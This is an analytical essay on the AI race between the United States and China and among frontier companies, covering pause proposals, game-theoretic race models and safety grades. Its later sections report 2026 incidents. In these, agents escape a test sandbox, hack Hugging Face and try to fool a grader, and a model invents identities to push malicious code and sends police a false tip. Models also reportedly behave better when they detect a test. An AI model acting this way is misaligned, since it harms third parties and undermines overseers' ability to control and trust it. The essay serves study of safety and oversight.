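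The United States and China have also begun to talk. Before the two countries' September dialogue, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested they start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. The White House then announced steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

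A hotline between two governments could stop an accident from turning into a war, but it would not slow development. It matters to the race mainly as evidence of intentions. Governments that report their failures to each other have some reason to believe each other later, when an agreement would require much more of them.

### Pausing first or pacing without a pause

How much the United States can slow down alone depends on its lead. Amodei writes in his November essay that American frontier companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also says they are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other. So a single company could slow down only very briefly without losing its lead, and the country as a whole could do so for somewhat longer.

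Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. Companies would keep training models but would take longer to make each one safe. He suggests a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic has begun to try a few such measures itself. He thinks a full pause would delay AI's benefits and risk letting an authoritarian state build powerful AI first.

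Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would have the United States pause, then negotiate, and race only if the talks failed. The pause is meant to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If development had to resume, they would also try to slow China down.

They welcome Amodei's waiting period but think it is too short. They estimate that if it took effect in January 2027 and covered every improvement in models, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. They would prefer to limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research, which would restrict progress directly and wouldn't require officials to judge how dangerous each model is.

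The United States could adopt Amodei's waiting period of 2 to 5 months even if China did not slow down, because it fits within the lead of 6 to 12 months he describes. It could not get the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires. It also could not easily get the extra year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment research, which would use up or exceed that lead. Getting that much time would require China to slow down too, either voluntarily or because it lacked chips. Amodei's third step therefore matters more than he suggests.

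Lifland's plan has a serious weakness too. China could keep working during the talks, and a six-month pause might use up most or all of the American lead. If the talks then failed, the United States would have less room to be careful. He would need early evidence of Chinese restraint, such as inspections of large data centers within the first few months, to know whether to continue. Large clusters of chips are fairly easy to monitor, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, though that may change as algorithms improve.

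An agreement strong enough to work could also be dangerous. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that international limits could concentrate power and AI development in fewer hands, or unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments. Someone who fears dictatorship most could therefore oppose both a race and a badly designed treaty. These risks are a reason to ask who would enforce the limits and who could remove them.

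The choice between the two plans depends mainly on how long it takes to learn to build superintelligence safely. If a few months of extra care are enough, Amodei's approach avoids most of the drawbacks of a pause. If it takes many years, slowing down only as far as the American lead allows won't provide enough time, and by waiting, the United States would give up its best chance to negotiate. Nobody has good evidence that a few months would be enough, which seems to me a reason to begin negotiating now under either plan.

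### Forecast or choice

A person who calls the race "inevitable" may be predicting what others will do, or may be presenting their own decision as a prediction. To tell the difference, we can ask whether the race would still happen if the speaker, and everyone the speaker can influence, acted differently.

Whether the race can be avoided depends on who is asking. An engineer who resigns from an AI company can safely predict that the work will go on. The head of one frontier company can predict much the same, since its rivals are only months behind. But the heads of all the American frontier companies, acting together with the president, can't treat American progress as outside their control. The only part they have to predict is what China and a few others would do.

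That forecast would be much stronger if China kept racing after a verified American pause and a serious offer of a deal. It would also be stronger if small groups could train dangerous systems with ordinary equipment, because inspectors could no longer find them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think better algorithms will eventually make such training easier. This supports the claim that someone will build advanced AI one day, but the argument for racing depends on someone building it soon, and years of delay could be enough to change how safely they do it.

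Other evidence would suggest that racing is a choice. The speaker might blame the race on a lack of rules while working against those rules, or turn down a workable agreement. Governments might also succeed in slowing AI when they want to, as the US government did this summer. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined it. Both cases involved finished models, and secret training would be harder to stop. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that no government can hold back a frontier company.

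Forecasters can predict that governments will race if nothing changes, yet still treat the race as avoidable and recommend against it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Lawfare that the group's earlier work, *AI 2027*, was a "scenario forecast". Its sequel, *AI 2040*, includes a plan for an international slowdown.

Amodei's change of mind between January and September shows how much such judgments can change. His view of the danger changed a great deal in those eight months, though Chinese policy may have changed little. The United States has not yet offered China a verified mutual pause, so claims about how China would respond, including the claim that it would never agree, have not been tested.

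## Checking what one more careful company does to the race

Until governments agree on limits, a company that considers its rivals careless has to decide whether to join the race. Joining lowers the overall risk only if the company's care removes more risk than its presence adds. In the earlier invented example, joining did more harm than good if it added more than 3.75 points to everyone's risk. Nobody has measured how much risk a real company adds, but researchers have modeled how a new company adds it, and OpenAI and Anthropic are two real cases.

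### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

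Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the team expects to gain εse/μ. But with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

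s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

As more teams join, each becomes less likely to win, so it expects to suffer less often from its own carelessness. Getting ahead is as valuable as before, so every team cuts more corners. With e = 1, the risk of disaster is:

| Maximum capability (μ) | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 60% |
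| 4 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

When μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When μ is 4, capability matters much more than dropping precautions, and the race is dangerous only if many teams compete.

Adding teams can also make the race safer, if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. When skill matters a lot, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%. With μ at 1, where skill matters less, the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

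None of these teams is careful on principle, so the model doesn't directly test the case for a careful entrant. If a third team that always takes every precaution joins the two-team race with a 50% risk, the same method gives it only about a 4% chance of winning. The other two respond by lowering their safety from 0.50 to 0.48, and the overall risk stays at almost exactly 50%. If the newcomer instead competes like the others, the risk rises to 67%.

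In this example, the careful team does almost no good because it can help only by winning, and its precautions stop it from winning. It would do more good if it were much more capable than its rivals or could persuade them to be more careful, which is the approach Anthropic mainly relies on.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), so a lead only improves a country's odds of winning. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead decides the winner.

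Armstrong and his co-authors had concluded that teams generally take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also revised this finding, pointing out that two countries may compete less if they discover that one is far ahead. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads decide the race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise found that two firms find it harder to hold back together when they can hide their progress, because either could gain a large lead before the other responds. A careful company might therefore do some good by showing outsiders how capable its unreleased models are.

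Extra competitors still add risk in more recent models. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do that firm more harm than good.

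Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates a 53% risk of catastrophe with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project as an assumption and fitted the model to it, so the differences between the estimates are more informative than the estimates themselves. Gan also assumes that an extra company adds no danger unless it makes the others hurry. In a version where each company brings its own danger, companies sometimes slow down as more of them join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

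A careful company could offset some of this if its rivals copied its restraint. According to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's summary (2026) of the Bueno de Mesquita paper, rivals should slow down when one company credibly commits to moving cautiously. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect, and its promise to go slowly would be easier to believe than a company's because the project wouldn't need to sell anything.

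Gan is less hopeful. With three companies, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each surviving company would get anyway. With four companies, the prize must be more than eight times that amount. If one of three companies almost stops its capabilities research, the others cut the share of computing power they use for it from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule holding all three to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%.

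A careful company that takes the lead may also make its rivals more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simple race game, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's last move. Company boards may behave differently from people playing a game. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two rival countries and found that if they are only moderately hostile, the one behind won't use a risky technology before it catches up. So how hostile the rivals are could matter as much as who is ahead.

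### From DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic

Both OpenAI and Anthropic began as alternatives to a company that their founders distrusted. Musk testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI when OpenAI started, and that "there was no counterbalance", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reports. This fits Altman's 2015 email about getting there before Google. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's real concern was winning the race. Both accounts could be true, since a company that falls far behind Google can't do much to counterbalance it.

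In 2021, a group of researchers left OpenAI and started Anthropic. According to Lawfare, their leader, Amodei, feared that OpenAI was not taking the dangers of AI seriously enough. By then, the wish for a more careful alternative had helped increase the number of leading laboratories from one to three.

The clearest sign that Anthropic sped up a rival comes from late 2022. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, four people told Reuters that when OpenAI heard Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later co-wrote a paper that credited Anthropic with delaying its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. If both accounts are right, the rumor of Anthropic's chatbot started a rush even though Anthropic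 held back the product itself.

This is good evidence that a careful company changed a rival's release date, but we can't tell by how much. OpenAI could get ChatGPT ready in two weeks, so it would probably have released something like it soon anyway. We also can't tell whether an earlier ChatGPT brought AGI forward by a similar amount, by much more, or hardly at all.

OpenAI's founding probably had a larger effect. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about the company, concluded that nobody else in Silicon Valley or China was willing to spend such enormous sums on ever-larger language models until ChatGPT showed that people wanted them. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but its leaders treated them as an emergency only after ChatGPT came out. OpenAI moved first and others followed, but we can't tell from this how long Google would have waited without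 OpenAI.

### The charge against Anthropic's founders

Some people who share Anthropic's worries about AI say that its founders did a great deal to speed up AI development before they left OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. In January 2020, he and three other future founders of Anthropic co-wrote a paper on "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's performance improves with more data, more computing power and a larger model, so anyone who read it could see what to try next.

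According to Hao, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of the best chips then available, at a time when doctoral students at top universities felt lucky to have ten. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand at once to train GPT-3, but some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it would have a lead and time to be careful.

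OpenAI's lead was hard to protect. In 2020 it published a paper about GPT-3 and began selling access to the model. Hao reports that DeepMind then put more resources into language models and that researchers at Google and Meta asked their bosses to do the same. An earlier demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 had helped win over Bill Gates, the last holdout at Microsoft against investing $1 billion in OpenAI.

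Defenders of the founders reply that others would soon have built such models anyway. Google's hesitation counts against "soon", though not against "eventually".

They also argue that it was safer to build large language models early. Chips keep improving, so if nobody had tried until 2025, progress would have been much more sudden once someone did, and researchers would have had less time to study weaker systems first. Critics answer that the boom after ChatGPT also increased investment in chips, which are now more advanced than they would have been without it. One defender conceded this in an online exchange. Amodei's view also weakens the argument. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and if he is right, the extra years with GPT-3 were less useful than they seem.

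The last reply is that things would have been much worse if nobody at the leading companies cared about catastrophe. Someone who makes this reply can accept that the founders sped things up, as the same defender does. The disagreement is then about whether the founders' influence was worth the lost time.

I think the critics are right that the GPT-3 work accelerated the field, but Anthropic's founders did that work at OpenAI, so the charge applies more to them than to Anthropic. When they left, OpenAI gained a competitor but lost some of the people who had built GPT-3, so the net effect on the field's speed is unclear. In interviews with people who work on AI safety for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), one of the more common answers to a question about the movement's mistakes was that its support for the leading AGI companies had led to a race, but the interviewees didn't reach a consensus.

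### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Anthropic's founders say the company makes up for any acceleration by improving the rest of the industry. Anthropic first adopts a safety practice and shows that a company can follow it and still succeed. If it publishes the method, rivals can use it without inventing their own. Researchers who care about the practice prefer to work at Anthropic, so rivals adopt it to compete for staff. Customers and journalists may ask for it too. Finally, legislators can require everyone to do what several companies already do voluntarily.

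Amodei's main evidence comes from Anthropic's recruits. At his request, they tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He says a few such messages raise a company's interest in the practice "almost without fail". He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because it happens quietly.

This is plausible, but Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much researchers care about it.

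Customers press companies to fix the faults they notice. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release new models has given companies powerful reasons to build better alignment tools. If he is right, some of the improvement would have come without Anthropic. But customers have less reason to demand protection for other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may invest too little in preventing them.

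The best-documented case of copying is the safety framework, a company's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies also copied Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research group, counts 11 other companies that have adopted a framework.

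Some companies took much longer. Steven Adler, who writes about AI safety, notes in *Don't rely on a race to the top* that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic. By then Meta had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that it would publish one, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason it did.

Adler calls this the "adoption problem". Competition can push companies to be safer, but it can't ensure that every company is safe enough, and a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. He wants laws that set a minimum standard, and acknowledges that Anthropic doesn't seem to have claimed that a race to the top would be sufficient. Amodei now asks for such laws too.

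Rivals can also copy a company when it lowers its standards. GovAI worries that others will use the third version of Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The *International AI Safety Report* also finds limited evidence that companies' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

Embedded evaluators seem to be spreading faster. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026, and later that month the White House accord asked each of its six signatories to have an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in mid-November. That looks like a race to the top, but OpenAI had reasons to act besides Anthropic's commitment, including the attacks by its own agents and the accord itself.

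### Two races at once

Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one to be safer and one to build superintelligence. He has a low opinion of Anthropic's standards, so he doesn't think the added influence is worth speeding up the field, especially since a company can also influence its rivals from second place or a tie for first.

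To justify pushing for first place, Anthropic would have to show that leading gives it enough extra influence to make up for speeding up the race. The history of safety frameworks suggests that a company can have influence without leading. When Anthropic published its policy in 2023, OpenAI had the most capable public model, yet it followed with its own policy within months. Embedded evaluators spread while Anthropic was in the lead, and that lead may have helped them spread faster, but the incident at OpenAI and pressure from the White House could explain the faster spread just as well.

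The two races also affect each other. When a careful company publishes a better safety method, its rivals become safer at any given speed, so they can go faster for the same risk. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody changed pace. But the companies respond by putting 61% of their computing power into capabilities instead of 50%, so the risk falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. Publishing the method still helps, but less than you would expect from testing the method alone.

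### Telling influence from acceleration

We can start to check a company's claim that its presence has made the industry safer by looking at what its rivals copied. A practice that takes money or time is better evidence than a policy document, which they might have published to look good. We should also count what they copied that could speed up the race, such as a chatbot or a method for training larger models. So far, the safety practices that have spread furthest concern how companies build and test their models. Safety frameworks and evaluators can lead a company to delay a particular model, but neither limits the industry's overall pace.

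It also matters how soon rivals copied the practice and whether anything else happened in between. If several rivals adopt a practice within weeks, before any law or scandal, the example probably worked, but it may have made little difference if they adopt the practice just before a government deadline. A delay that would be acceptable in most industries can be too long in this one, because companies can release several generations of models in 17 months, and any of them might have needed the safeguards.

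Release dates are the best evidence of acceleration, but they don't show when a company had originally planned to launch. To know whether a newcomer made its rivals hurry, we need their schedules from before and after they heard about it. The ChatGPT story is useful because people inside OpenAI described how the plan changed. Court cases and embedded evaluators could produce more such evidence.

The same evidence could count in Anthropic's favor. In November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If rivals that had planned to train new models this winter also wait, without a law requiring it, Anthropic will have shown that a race to the top can slow the industry down. If they start sooner to take advantage of the gap, Anthropic's delay will have slowed the race by less than its full length.

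## Checking whether the builder is more careful than its rivals

A company can make up for the risk it adds only if it is more careful than its competitors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic began with that aim. In September 2026, both warned the public that systems like their own could endanger humanity, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. A company that gives such a warning at least recognizes the danger, but since both gave it, we can't use it to tell which is the safer builder.

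People who say "we are more careful" often don't say which rivals they are comparing themselves to. A company could be much safer than xAI but no safer than Google DeepMind. If Google DeepMind is the rival most likely to win, the comparison with xAI is irrelevant.

AI companies also seldom say whether they are careful enough. A company can be the most careful in its industry without being fit to build superintelligence, just as the safest airline in a country may still be too dangerous to fly with. Comparing companies with each other can't settle whether any of them is careful enough, so someone also has to compare their precautions with the danger.

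### How independent experts grade the companies

The broadest comparison is the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test them before release and protects whistleblowers.

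Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, against fixed standards and not against each other. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas. The table shows the overall results and three of the areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

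| Company | Overall | Score (A = 4) | Risk assessment | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
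| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Anthropic came first, as it had in the previous edition, two letter grades ahead of xAI but only about a third of a letter ahead of OpenAI. Its largest lead over OpenAI is in governance. In risk assessment and existential safety, the areas most directly concerned with catastrophe, the two companies have the same letter grades, though OpenAI scored slightly higher in risk assessment. The index therefore supports calling Anthropic safer than xAI much more strongly than calling it safer than OpenAI.

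The experts judged that no company was careful enough. They gave none of them more than a D+ for existential safety and called the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate". They complained that much of the research would help developers detect a misbehaving model but not prevent the misbehavior, and that the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause. David Krueger, one of the seven experts, called the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" in comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy could give every company a higher grade on the same evidence, but the ranking would probably change less than the grades.

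The index also has weaknesses. It relies mostly on what companies publish, and the institute admits that it can't verify their claims or easily tell a secretive company from a careless one. This favors companies that publish a lot, and Anthropic's best grade, a B+, is for sharing information. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the 2025 statement against superintelligence that Tegmark helped organize, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with him. Grades such as a C+ and a C also can't be converted into probabilities like the 15% and 30% in the earlier invented example.

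Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) compares models instead of companies. Its index, launched on December 1, combines four public tests with one of its own to measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One test checks whether the refusals hold when a user tries to get around them. The index is useful to customers, but the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing, after the testers had turned safeguards down, and nobody had asked the models to harm the people they targeted. A model could refuse harmful requests very reliably and still be dangerous in those conditions.

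### Three incidents in 2026

The AI Safety Index covers evidence up to June 3. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with their usual refusals reduced for the test. The AI agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but they got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was quick to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face once it knew they were responsible, but it took about a week to find out. Hugging Face told the public first, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, when it still didn't know whose agents had attacked it. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal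 alarm went off at OpenAI two days later, and on July 20 the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around the end of May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI's handling of these warnings is better evidence of carelessness than the break-in itself, because staff had a chance to act on them.

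OpenAI (2026) responded by shutting down the research model that had led the attack and tightening its controls "at the cost of research velocity". It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, to study the agents' behavior. By late August it had paused some work on models and delayed its next flagship.

The outside review changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. Without access to the agents' records, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt OpenAI's first account.

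The second incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had given seven models a hacking exercise with internet access and without the developers' filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

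The misbehavior began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28, stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, and told the public on August 4. It has since tightened its limits on internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It accepts part of the blame, because it had given the agents internet access without such monitoring and had set up some runs so that the task appeared to have no permitted solution. But some agents also acted outside the permitted limits when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

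When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often, so confusion about what was real doesn't seem to explain the attacks on its own either. Anthropic called the model's behavior "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their outputs more often mentioned being in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. This disagreement is important because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test is no safer in ordinary use.

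On October 9 Anthropic itself disclosed some milder cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic told each agency, briefed the White House and called the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

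In one of these cases, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up tasks for random web pages and carry them out. The model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Its instructions forbade several kinds of action, but not submitting forms. The model submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police had received it as spam and never investigated it, but they called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

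Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the false tip, while OpenAI took about one week to trace the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a single web form is much easier to miss than a break-in that the victim has already announced.

### Why disclosure can make a careful company look worse

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many happen, how many the company finds and how many it publishes. In an invented example, one company has 10 incidents, finds 8 and publishes them all. Another has 40, finds 4 and publishes 2. The first company appears to have four times as many incidents as the second, but it has a quarter as many.

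Something similar could affect Anthropic's record. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests, and it found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A company that had the same incidents but never looked for them would have a cleaner record. Still, Anthropic started looking only after a rival's accident, and it had overlooked the January case for seven months.

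Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses other failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered. By spring the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded cheating, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. In April the company stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, during which it found faults in more than 10% of them. It later temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

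These admissions count both for and against Anthropic. A month's freeze is expensive, so it is good evidence of care. But critics of a race would predict that a company would make training tasks faster than it can check them. OpenAI found a similar fault in its own training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the rules.

Anthropic tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's ordinary models did nothing as severe. If this result is a good guide, a model's safety depends partly on slow, tedious checking, which a developer in a hurry can easily cut short.

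A company can't attribute every bad result to disclosing more than others. AISI ran the same exercise on models from both companies and searched all the records itself, so neither company's openness affected the count. Mythos 5, from the company with the better grade, went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35.

This result comes from one exercise, and the runs influenced each other because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Mythos 5 might also have been better at finding forbidden routes because it was more capable, but that would not be reassuring in a race to build more capable models. Anyone who says that Anthropic's greater care makes its models better behaved than OpenAI's needs to explain this result.

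Governments can make such comparisons fairer by requiring every company to report the problems it finds. The White House required this for security incidents in October, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Under such a rule, companies would gain less by keeping quiet about problems, although they could still avoid finding many by not looking hard.

### Whether the rivals are careless

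The race claim also depends on the other builders being careless, and people who make it often have Chinese companies in mind. All three Chinese developers in the AI Safety Index did badly, but so did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, which came last. A company's nationality is therefore a poor guide to how careful it is.

Moonshot, a Chinese company that the index doesn't cover, is a harder case. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Companies advertise their models with such scores, so Moonshot accepted a weaker selling point for safety.

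But 81% is far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot also released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone can now run Kimi K3.1 Pro without Moonshot's supervision or try to train the missing skills back into it, and Moonshot can't recall it. Some Chinese rivals do take precautions, but a critic could still reasonably call this release reckless.

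Open weights can also help defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack, the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It doesn't regard this as an argument against safeguards, but its experience shows that restricting a model can also reduce safety. Two companies that are both trying to be careful could therefore make opposite decisions about releasing weights.

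A rival may also be careful because its government requires it. The Future of Life Institute says that Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation, not the company's own leadership on safety. A precaution protects people about equally well whether a company takes it out of conviction or because the law requires it. Legal rules may even be more dependable, since they also apply to the company's domestic competitors.

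### What outsiders can see and publish

Outsiders can see only part of how careful a company is. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to let independent evaluators work inside the company, but on different terms. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR employees work inside Anthropic much as government examiners work inside a bank, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

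OpenAI has agreements with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, as OpenAI explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI has brought in more groups than Anthropic, but Anthropic appears to give its one group more freedom.

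The agreed scope of an outside review can matter more than the right to publish it. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, but its staff had missed the warnings in May and June. Both groups could read about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought that week, but their assignment did not cover the decision to let the test continue, which the public learned about from OpenAI's own report. Delays also matter, because a report published three months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

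METR works inside both companies, so it is unusually well placed to compare them, if its agreements allow that. Its work can also uncover problems before it publishes anything. For example, Anthropic found the January incident while preparing records for METR.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will tell them where to look. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that statements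 about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

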